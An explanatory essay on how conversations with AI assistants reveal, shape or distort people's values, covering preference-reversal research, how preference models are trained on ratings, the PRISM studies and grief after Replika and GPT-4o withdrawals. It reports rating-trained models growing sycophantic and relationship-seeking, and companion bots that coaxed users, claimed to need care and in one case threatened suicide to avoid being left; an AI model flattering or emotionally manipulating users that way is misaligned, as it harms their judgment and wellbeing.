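# How interaction with AI systems reveals, shapes and distorts human values and preferences

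## Values, preferences and three things an AI can do to them

People bring personal decisions to chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants run on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a typical case. Someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay. The person asks an AI model what to consider, and the model sets out points on both sides and leaves the decision to them.

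The exchange may reveal a value the person already had. They might read a line about their partner's life in the current city, feel relieved at the thought of staying, and realize that the relationship had mattered most all along. The exchange may also change how much weight they give a value. If the model spends four paragraphs on career growth and one on the partner, the person may end up more ambitious, even without a recommendation. It may also distort the person's values. Suppose they asked mostly about salary because they didn't understand that part, and the model tells them, on that basis, that they care most about money. They accept the description and move, though they would have rejected it if they had spent an hour considering the facts honestly.

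Rahman and colleagues point out that a model that gives no advice still chooses which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. In their experiment, which used a version of this dilemma, short conversations shifted people's priorities for a while. So knowing that a model made no recommendation tells us very little about which of these things happened.

### The basic terms

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses it as "Agent A prefers X to Y" and classes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. Tonight the person with the job offer prefers moving to staying, but that may change by tomorrow.

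A value is a lasting idea of what matters, such as achievement or loyalty to the people close to you. It guides many choices, and people use it to judge their own preferences. Most people hold both of these values, so hard cases are decided by their value priorities, the relative weight they give to different values during a particular judgment. According to Rahman and colleagues, a person's overall hierarchy of values usually shifts only over years, while the priorities active at a given moment respond to context and best predict the choice made then. A ten-minute chat could therefore sway the decision about the job without changing the person's character.

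The same preference can rest on different values. One person takes a job out of ambition, another because the salary would pay for a parent's care. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) bases an experiment on this difference, using everyday dilemmas in which two opposed values favour different options. Each dilemma has four generated adviser replies, one for each pairing of a recommendation with a value used to justify it. Some replies therefore recommend the option that a participant's own values would favour but justify it with the opposing value, a mismatch that the final choice alone would not reveal.

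Outsiders often see only the choice. If the person signs the contract, an economist may infer that they prefer the job. A preference inferred from a choice is called a revealed preference. If the person tells the AI that they would rather stay, that is a stated preference. Neither automatically overrides the other. The person might have signed because of a debt, or told the AI what sounds decent to say about a partner.

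Both might also be accurate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values all operate at once and can point in different directions. A person can want to be rid of their current boss by Friday and also want to be someone who doesn't uproot a partner. (Kanwal and Tran use "preference" for all four layers, which is broader than the usage here.)

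### Rankings that depend on the question

A preference can be revealed only if it already exists. Standard theories of rational choice assume that it does, and they also require procedure invariance, meaning that a person's ranking should not depend on the method used to elicit it. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing two objects. The heavier one comes out heavier whether they are placed on a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale.

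Preferences fail this test. The classic demonstration is *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), which used pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, for an average of $3.94.

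In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. If both tasks measured the same underlying ranking, students should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they later reversed them as when they stayed consistent, so the reversals did not come from indifference between the bets.

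Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the two tasks direct attention to different things. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win, since that is already in dollars, and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss. People adjust too little, so the $16 prize keeps the price high. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, and the safe bet's 99% chance of winning counts for more. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The size of the prizes affected what people bid but not what they chose, while the size of the losses did the reverse.

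A third experiment used real winnings, long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider, and most of its 14 participants still reversed. Lichtenstein then tried to talk some of them out of it. One interview, whose transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, was with a student who always chose the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She walked him through what economists call a money pump. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points, trades it for the safe bet he likes better, and sells that back to her for 401. He now has no bet and 149 fewer points, and she can start again. He saw the problem at once ("I'm losing money") but could not fix it. Pricing the long shot below 400 felt false to him because he thought it was worth more. Choosing it over the safe bet also felt false, because he would be happier playing the safe bet.

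In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) found the same effect on a casino floor in Las Vegas, where 44 volunteers played with their own money. Among the favourable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they then priced the riskier one higher. This gave economists less reason to dismiss the effect as a quirk of students playing for small stakes. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and listed thirteen ways it might be an artefact. They controlled for these and, as Slovic recounts, the reversals still occurred.

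In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) let participants say they were indifferent and had one group keep a written record of their answers as they went. That group still reversed in the classic direction 19% of the time. Other economists did eliminate reversals, in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A decision about moving cities for a job has none of these, since people face it only a few times in their lives and never see how the other choice would have turned out.

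Moral judgments show the same pattern as judgments about gambles. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, described pairs of programmes for treating an invented cancer. One programme saved more patients but left them with a painful symptom, while the other saved fewer but removed the symptom. People who chose between the two programmes, or rated them, favoured the more effective one about 60% of the time. Others filled in the survival rate that would make the two equally ethical to fund. This made them give survival more weight, and their answers implied a preference for the more effective programme in 85% of cases.

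Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, rather than retrieving them from a stored ranking. He illustrates this with an old joke in which a baseball umpire says of balls and strikes that "they ain't nothing till I call them." He doesn't claim this for every preference, but has in mind those about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs and careers.

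The umpire's claim is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students liked money and disliked risk in both tasks, but the weight they gave to each changed between tasks, and their ranking changed as a result. If the job decision works the same way, the person already cares about both the career and the partner before any AI gets involved, and a good question can reveal either concern. Which one matters more to them may not be settled until somebody asks.

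Revealing a preference therefore can't be cleanly separated from shaping it. A request for "the main things to weigh" is an elicitation procedure, and the model's list is part of it. Kanwal and Tran state that elicitation is itself an intervention in how preferences form. There are still differences of degree. If people rank the partner first whether they list pros and cons, imagine life in each city in five years, or name the salary that would make up for leaving, the conversation can fairly be said to reveal that preference. If the answer changes with the format, then the format did much to shape it.

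Human advisers face this problem too. Slovic and two colleagues proposed that people who design surveys on the value of wetlands or clean air should see themselves as architects building a defensible answer, because respondents may not already have one. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who saw that this makes a doctor's job harder. A doctor who explains the treatment options is helping to construct the patient's preference, and MacLean thought the doctor should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An AI that discusses the job offer is in much the same position, but it advises far more people.

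### Influence in both directions

People shape the assistants too. Developers first train a model to predict text from a large body of writing. They then show people alternative answers from the model and ask which is better. They use these judgments to train a preference model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well on that model. Ratings are only part of the training, since developers also use written principles and tasks whose answers a computer can check. Still, the reply about the job offer partly reflects what earlier raters liked, and it may affect what its readers like when they rate the next version. Preference reversals complicate this loop. In a further study by Lemli and Landy, people gave more weight to survival rates when they judged two treatments side by side than when they judged them one after another. If the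 same is true of AI answers, a rater comparing two answers may reward qualities that matter less to a user who reads only one.

### Wanting to want something

If outside influence is unavoidable, a change can't be bad merely because it came from outside. A common way to distinguish bad changes from others is to look at what people think of their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" supplied the standard terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire.

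Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins anyway, this unwilling addict can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", an addict who has the same two conflicting desires but no preference between them (lecture handout, MIT OpenCourseWare). If both men take the drug every day, their revealed preferences are identical, and no record of their behaviour would show that only one of them cares which desire wins.

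The person with the job offer may be in a milder version of this position, drawn to the new title but wishing they weren't. Here, endorsement means approving, on informed reflection, of having a preference or of how it arose. Frankfurt's example doesn't cover approval of how a preference arose. Someone might be content to want the job but still object on learning that an assistant had talked up careers because earlier raters enjoyed reading about them.

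We can use endorsement to provisionally define distortion as a change in someone's values, or a misreading of them, that the person would reject on informed reflection. This includes cases where the AI mistakes someone's questions about salary for a love of money, and cases where the person comes to love money but would be dismayed to see how that happened.

The definition is disputed for good reasons. One is that a person's approval of a change can come from the same influence that caused it. An assistant that makes someone more ambitious may also make them glad to be ambitious, and the change would then not count as distortion. A related worry arises even without AI. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and risk, and people can sincerely endorse wanting less because little was available to them. The definition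 can also count too much as distortion. Even after reflection, a smoker might reject a public health campaign's attempt to change the habit, though most people think the attempt was right.

The last difficulty, which follows from the gambling experiments, is that a person's answer about what they would reject on informed reflection may also depend on how the question is asked. Tests of legitimate value change are therefore based on both the person's verdict and how the change came about.

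## Reading people's values from their choices and ratings

When a rater picks one AI answer over another, the developer has a record of that choice and wants to infer what the rater values. That inference requires several assumptions, which are fairly easy to see in the formula behind most preference models.

### From a choice to a number

Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

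P(A over B) is the probability that a person offered answers A and B picks A. The utilities uA and uB are numbers for how much the person likes each answer, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the person likes both answers equally, uA − uB is zero and the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both utilities doesn't change the probability.

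Developers run the formula backwards, using the share of raters who picked A (P) to solve for the gap, ln(P/(1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 100 people ask about a job offer and compare a flattering answer with a plainer one, and 60 prefer the flattering one on the spot. The inferred gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or +0.41, so training on these choices pushes the assistant toward flattery.

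Now suppose someone asks the same 100 people a week later whether they endorse that preference, and only 35 do. If we treat endorsement as a choice too, the gap changes sign, to ln(0.35/0.65), or −0.62. At least 25 of the 60 people who clicked no longer endorse their choice. Nobody could learn this from the first data set, because the 60 clicks would look the same if everyone still endorsed them. The example is plausible because users do approve of conversations that weaken their own judgment, and their liking for an AI can decline over a month.

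The calculation also assumes that people are fairly good at picking what they like. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe the usual assumption as "noisily rational" choice: people mostly pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. We can make this explicit by multiplying the gap by a number c for how reliably someone picks what they like. Three different gaps then fit the 60% result perfectly: 0.41 with c = 1, 0.81 with c = 0.5 (a more careless chooser), and −0.41 with c = −1 (someone who tends to pick what they like less).

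Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. As Franklin and colleagues summarize it, observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their level of rationality. Inferring both also requires a normative assumption about what it means to choose well. A negative c seems implausible when someone is choosing between two paragraphs of career advice, but less so when they are choosing whether to smoke.

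Averaging creates another problem, because very different populations can produce the same 60%. Everyone might pick flattery 60% of the time, or half the people might pick it 90% of the time (a gap of +2.20) and the other half only 30% of the time (a gap of −0.85). A developer who pools the choices gets a gap of +0.41 in both cases, even though no one in the divided population has that gap.

Counting choices also hides how much people care. Suppose 60 people enjoy the flattery a little, worth +1 each on a common scale, while the other 40 find it insulting, worth −5 each. The total is 60 − 200 = −140, but flattery still wins the count by 60 to 40. The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, so someone who always picks the very slightly nicer answer appears to have an enormous preference for it.

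### Choosing for a machine that learns

Developers who train on people's choices often also assume that people choose the same way whether or not a machine is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this assumption with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection neither gets anything, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. People tend to refuse offers below about 30% of the sum, which makes the game a standard measure of concern for fairness.

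In the first experiment, 213 people accepted or rejected 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half the proposals carried a human icon and half an AI icon. Offers ran from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training. The group training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers (t = 2.62, p = 0.01), while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often.

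Those participants might have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would pay them better in the later session. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the controls did (p < 0.001 in each case). They also turned down more of the $4 offers, which count as fair.

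This generosity cost participants little. The researchers paid out 5% of one randomly drawn round, so refusing a $3 offer put at most 15 cents at risk. With 24 rounds in the draw, the expected loss was less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes rise, so the effect might shrink if fairness cost a week's pay.

The change in behaviour seems to last at least into a second session. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments, then invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier kept up their new behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

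People may have behaved differently when training the AI because they value fairness or because they felt observed. The best evidence that they sincerely value fairness comes from participants who trained an AI for strangers, since they gave up money for fairness that would only help other people, though they may have hoped that others would do the same for them. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) changed the incentives so that the AI would learn how to respond to proposals that the participants or other people would make later. Participants training it for their own use could earn money by accepting low offers and also teach the AI to accept low offers from them. People still rejected unfair offers, so they were not just maximizing their earnings.

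But the webcam picture makes it hard to tell whether people changed their choices because they were training an AI or because they felt watched. People who feel watched may want to look fair, even when it costs them money. The picture appeared together with the message about training, and the control group saw neither. A group that saw the webcam without training anything would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the 2023 experiments didn't include one. The lasting change doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a habit can continue after its original cause is gone.

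Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In it, Kool suggests that the set-up may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out". Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* omits this doubt and reports that participants wanted to teach AI what is fair.

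People accepted fair offers much more often than unfair ones whether or not they were training anything, so they already cared about fairness. Most likely, the training message, the webcam or both made fairness a higher priority among their values. An AI that learned from these answers would therefore overestimate how much the same people care about fairness when no AI is learning from them.

Some people who train an AI don't want it to be fair. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours of its launch.

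### Taking advantage of a generous machine

People who want machines to be fair don't necessarily treat machines fairly. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a human or an AI. Cooperating in these games is risky because the partner may not do the same. Participants cooperated less with the AI. Mistrust doesn't explain this, since they expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human but reciprocated less.

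This can be consistent with the ultimatum-game experiments, where participants treated human and AI proposers alike, because the games test different things. Responders in the ultimatum game can punish a greedy partner, while participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiments could profit from a generous one. The same person could easily do both when the partner is a machine.

Later studies have found similar gaps, but not in every case. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games, including the ultimatum game, when an AI made the other side's choices. The equal treatment in the 2023 experiments may therefore not be typical. Treiman and colleagues suspect that their anonymous silhouettes provoked less emotion than a photo or a real person would have.

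*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, while the Japanese participants treated both about the same. Cooperation also depends on how the AI behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), 1,152 people played games that allowed some conversation with the partner. Some of the partners were language models with a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. The fair models got as much cooperation as humans did, even though they sometimes broke promises made before the game, while the selfish and cooperative ones got less.

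So it would be a mistake to read exploitation as a fixed human attitude to machines, or as proof that the exploiters don't care about fairness. People who care a great deal about fairness could make the same choices if they think that taking points from a program wrongs nobody.

### Asking people what they want

Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork. In late 2023, researchers built the PRISM data set by surveying 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries and then having them talk to AI models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The data set contains both stated and revealed preferences from the same people.

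For one survey question, respondents imagined instructing an AI and described in two to five sentences how it should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers by the values people mentioned. The table shows how many respondents took each position on some of these values.

| Value | Wanted it | Mixed | Wanted the opposite |
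|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and every other value in fewer than 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and objected to "political correctness" or "censorship". So if someone who trusts experts and someone who distrusts them both ask for a truthful answer about vaccines, they may disagree about which answer is truthful.

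Respondents disagreed about human-like behaviour in AI. One thought that "a false compassion would go a long way", while another called the idea of a human-sounding AI "very creepy". They also disagreed about guardrails, which some saw as protection and others as censorship.

The 18% who opposed influence often wanted the AI to leave decisions to the user. This is difficult because a model can shift people's priorities without recommending anything, as Rahman and colleagues found.

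These figures measure what people thought to mention in about 40 words. They don't show that the other 51% were indifferent to truth, since people may not bother to ask for something they already get. Sorting the answers also took judgment, and two human coders reached an agreement score of only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the same survey, PRISM participants rated the importance of an AI being factual and informative at about 89 out of 100 on average, so the format of the question again strongly affected the result.

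AI interviewers make it possible to ask open-ended questions in large studies. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used one to interview Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. However, the participants had already chosen to use Claude, and being interviewed by an AI may have affected their answers.

The written answers contain information that a choice between two replies leaves out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such a choice doesn't show why the person prefers one reply or how strongly. A rater also can't separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public, or ask for something that neither reply offers. Many respondents set conditions in their answers. One wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". If that person rejects a human-sounding reply one day and picks one the next day after asking for it, a developer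 who pools the two choices will see no clear preference.

Ratings can also work against a value that people sincerely hold. People who want the truth can train an AI to be less truthful because they don't recognize its errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, caught a model inventing things, but few people can do that on most subjects. The two cases illustrate the problem but are too few to estimate how often it happens, and the models date from 2023.

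### What the ratings reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what PRISM participants said they wanted with what they rewarded, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people. They compared only answers to the same message. Length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey did not ask about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. Answers with lists and headings scored about 1.9 points higher, and those with the language of refusals and disclaimers scored about 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrasing had almost no association with ratings, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100.

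People's stated priorities barely predicted which measurable features of the text they would reward. Word counts and stock phrases are poor measures of qualities such as creativity, so this weak link doesn't show that people don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues found a better match when they measured the qualities by other participants' perceptions. For example, participants who cared more about creativity gave slightly higher ratings to models that others had found creative. Longer answers may also have deserved some of their higher ratings, because the models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and at that size a slightly longer answer may well contain more information. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, whether or not they were.

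People's concrete requests in earlier conversations predicted how much weight they gave length in later ones, but their abstract priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

Chen and colleagues also found that an average can hide disagreement, as in the flattery example. The weight people put on length averaged 0.23 in standardized units, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, all else being equal. Identifying those people is much harder. Each person had a median of six conversations, and estimates from two random halves of someone's record were almost unrelated. A model of the whole group predicted 65.8% of choices correctly, and adding the best personal information raised that by only 0.13 percentage points.

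In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained new models on the PRISM ratings using direct preference optimization, which uses the choice formula directly in training, without a separate preference model. The utility of an answer becomes β × ln(p/p₀), where p is the new model's probability of giving that answer, p₀ is the original model's, and β is a setting that limits how far the new model can move from the original. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones until the utilities fit people's choices.

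This can make a model nearly always give the answer that only a small majority prefers. With the 60–40 split in favour of flattery and β set to 0.1, a common value, a perfect fit would multiply the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started out choosing evenly between the two would then flatter people 98% of the time. Real training doesn't fit the choices perfectly, but it pushes in the same direction.

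For the experiment, 530 PRISM participants returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta, and another had a description of the participant in its instructions. The other two were trained on PRISM ratings, one using everyone's pooled ratings and the other adapted to the individual. Participants preferred both models trained on ratings, and adapting to the individual added little.

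Those two models also wrote more, were more sycophantic (readier to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and were more relationship-seeking, acting more like a friend. Kirk and colleagues found that people reward these traits in short evaluations, and warn of harm over the longer term. In the written answers from 2023, only 43 of the 1,500 participants asked for relationship-seeking behaviour, and 15 asked for the opposite.

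## What attachment to chatbots, and the wish for a human, show

PRISM's raters judged short conversations with models they had just encountered. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year has much more experience to judge from, but it is harder to tell what they value about it. They may like its tone, its memory of earlier conversations, or the habit of opening the app. When a company changes one of these and keeps the rest, users' reactions give some idea of which one mattered.

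People's reactions to losing a chatbot are an imperfect measure of how much they valued it. People usually ask more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, so a loss can increase the value they place on a thing as well as reveal it. Companies also rarely change only one thing at a time. But researchers could still learn something from two withdrawals, one by the companion app Replika and one by OpenAI, because both were abrupt and upset enough people.

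### Replika drops erotic role-play

Luka markets its chatbot Replika as "The AI companion who cares". Subscribers can make their chatbot a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and roughly half of users have a romantic relationship with it, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why, or how long the change would last. Many wrote of "heartbreak" and sudden "sexual rejection",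 and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original Replikas. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, accepted that the change had hurt people and said the only remedy was to return their partners unaltered. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, and the app is still banned there (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

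### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, but some users treated it as a companion. In early August 2025, the company replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old one. OpenAI had advertised the launch beforehand, so it was less of a surprise than Replika's update. But GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic, and thousands of people protested with petitions and testimonials under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" in a Reddit post quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a legacy option and tracked its usage to decide when to retire it.

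OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026. It had announced the decision two weeks earlier, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, GPT-4o was one of several models the company was retiring to move people to newer ones. Some users tried to keep a version going on their own computers, using the access that OpenAI still offered to software developers. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes others who had already been writing instructions to make new models behave like the old companion, or moving it to another company's platform.

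Like a count of raters' choices, the 0.1% figure doesn't measure how much each person cares. A petition overrepresents the people who care most. Together they suggest that a small minority valued the model a great deal, but they can't settle whether OpenAI should have kept it.

Governments can cause these losses too. A Chinese policy that took effect in July 2026 banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", and some users described an "emotional void" afterwards, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

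### Measuring the grief

De Freitas and colleagues first asked 101 Replika users, recruited from Reddit forums about the app, to rate eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member. To rate closeness, participants picked one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. They rated Replika above a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. These participants may be unusual, though. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suspect that they are more reclusive than average.

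Next, 120 users imagined that various things no longer existed and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Replika also scored above the users' favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character. The researchers worried that people might say "mourn" when they meant "be annoyed", so they asked about disappointment separately. Users expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, but to be just as disappointed by losing either one (75 in both cases).

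To study a real loss, the researchers collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their emotional tone. The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards.

The mood on a forum can change for unrelated reasons, so the researchers made two comparisons. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the update, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. The effect sizes are very large, with d = 1.84 against the previous year and 1.87 against the other update. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 counts as large. But this standard deviation measures how much the forums varied from day to day, not how much users' feelings varied, so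 these figures don't show how badly a typical user felt.

The researchers also read 100 of the posts classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 to losing it altogether. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so plenty of people reacted partly as dissatisfied customers.

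The team's later study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, added the GPT-5 launch and covered 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people. Boles reports that between the 30 days before each change and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Both studies found an increase on the Replika forum, but the later figure of 25 percentage points is more than twice the 11 points in the 2024 version, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how researchers sample and classify posts.

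In both communities, people wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these words are not clinical assessments, and he expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person.

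*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, found the same pattern and the same weakness. Some users accused developers of "murder", and many described symptoms of depression or separation distress. Few of these accounts included a standardized psychological measure, and none of the studies could establish cause.

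### What had they lost?

Perhaps people had lost a particular partner they loved. If so, an equally good substitute shouldn't console them, and an improvement might even hurt. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 302 users of companion apps, who each imagined one of three updates. When nothing changed, expected mourning averaged 14 out of 100. When the companion became better at understanding language, it averaged 21. In the third update, borrowed from the film *Her*, the companion became so capable that it could talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this was a technical improvement, but their expected mourning averaged 40.

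People who only wanted a capable chatbot had no reason to mourn either upgrade. The gap between 21 and 40 (d = 0.74) suggests that some participants wanted to be special to someone. However, participants only imagined the update, and they were less involved than the people who posted about Replika in 2023.

Another experiment, with 320 companion users, described an update that made the companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation. Expected mourning averaged 51, compared with 8 when nothing changed. When users could go back to the earlier version, the average was still 39. Perhaps they would still mourn because they would no longer trust the company, or because they would feel differently about a partner after seeing how easily someone could rewrite it.

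Others may have lost a listener who didn't judge them. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts by Replika users, which found several who thought their companion was better than real friends for this reason. In a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, reported by Silicon Canals, at least a third described some behaviour associated with attachment, such as missing their chatbot after time away, and 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. The best predictor of attachment was how much emotional support people felt they got, including freedom from judgment and a sense of privacy. This explains why a colder model would hurt, but it doesn't explain the *Her* result very well, because a companion that loves 600 other people can be just as patient and nonjudgmental.

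Routine may also matter. In the study comparing Replika with cars and pets, how often people used something explained about 17% of the variation in how much they expected to mourn its loss, while the kind of thing it was explained only 6%. This strongly supports a role for habit, but habit isn't the whole explanation, because the kind of thing still made a difference after the researchers allowed for use. Frequent use could also result from love, as it does between people.

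Some users simply lost a tool that worked for them. In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) distinguishes relying on what an AI can do from relying on one familiar partner, and suggests an experiment to tell them apart. Researchers would give people either their familiar persona or an unfamiliar assistant, matched as closely as possible for ability, memory and speed. If people got over the loss as soon as the new assistant worked equally well, they had been missing the old one's help.

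Efforts to rebuild GPT-4o fit several of these explanations. Someone who copies a companion's instructions and chat history to another platform clearly wants more than just a competent chatbot. But they are willing to accept a copy, and few widows would accept a copy of their husband. They may believe that the copy is the same partner, or they may have loved a manner of speaking that many systems could reproduce.

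Companies also design for attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending it. The study is small, but it shows how a product can exploit a person's wish to look after others.

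This explanation can be true alongside any of the others, because it concerns where an attachment came from, while they concern what the user is attached to. A user might love a particular companion because a company built it to seem needy. Whether that counts as distortion, as we have defined it, depends on what the user would think after learning how the product worked. Some would feel cheated, while others might say that their human relationships also began with someone trying hard to be liked.

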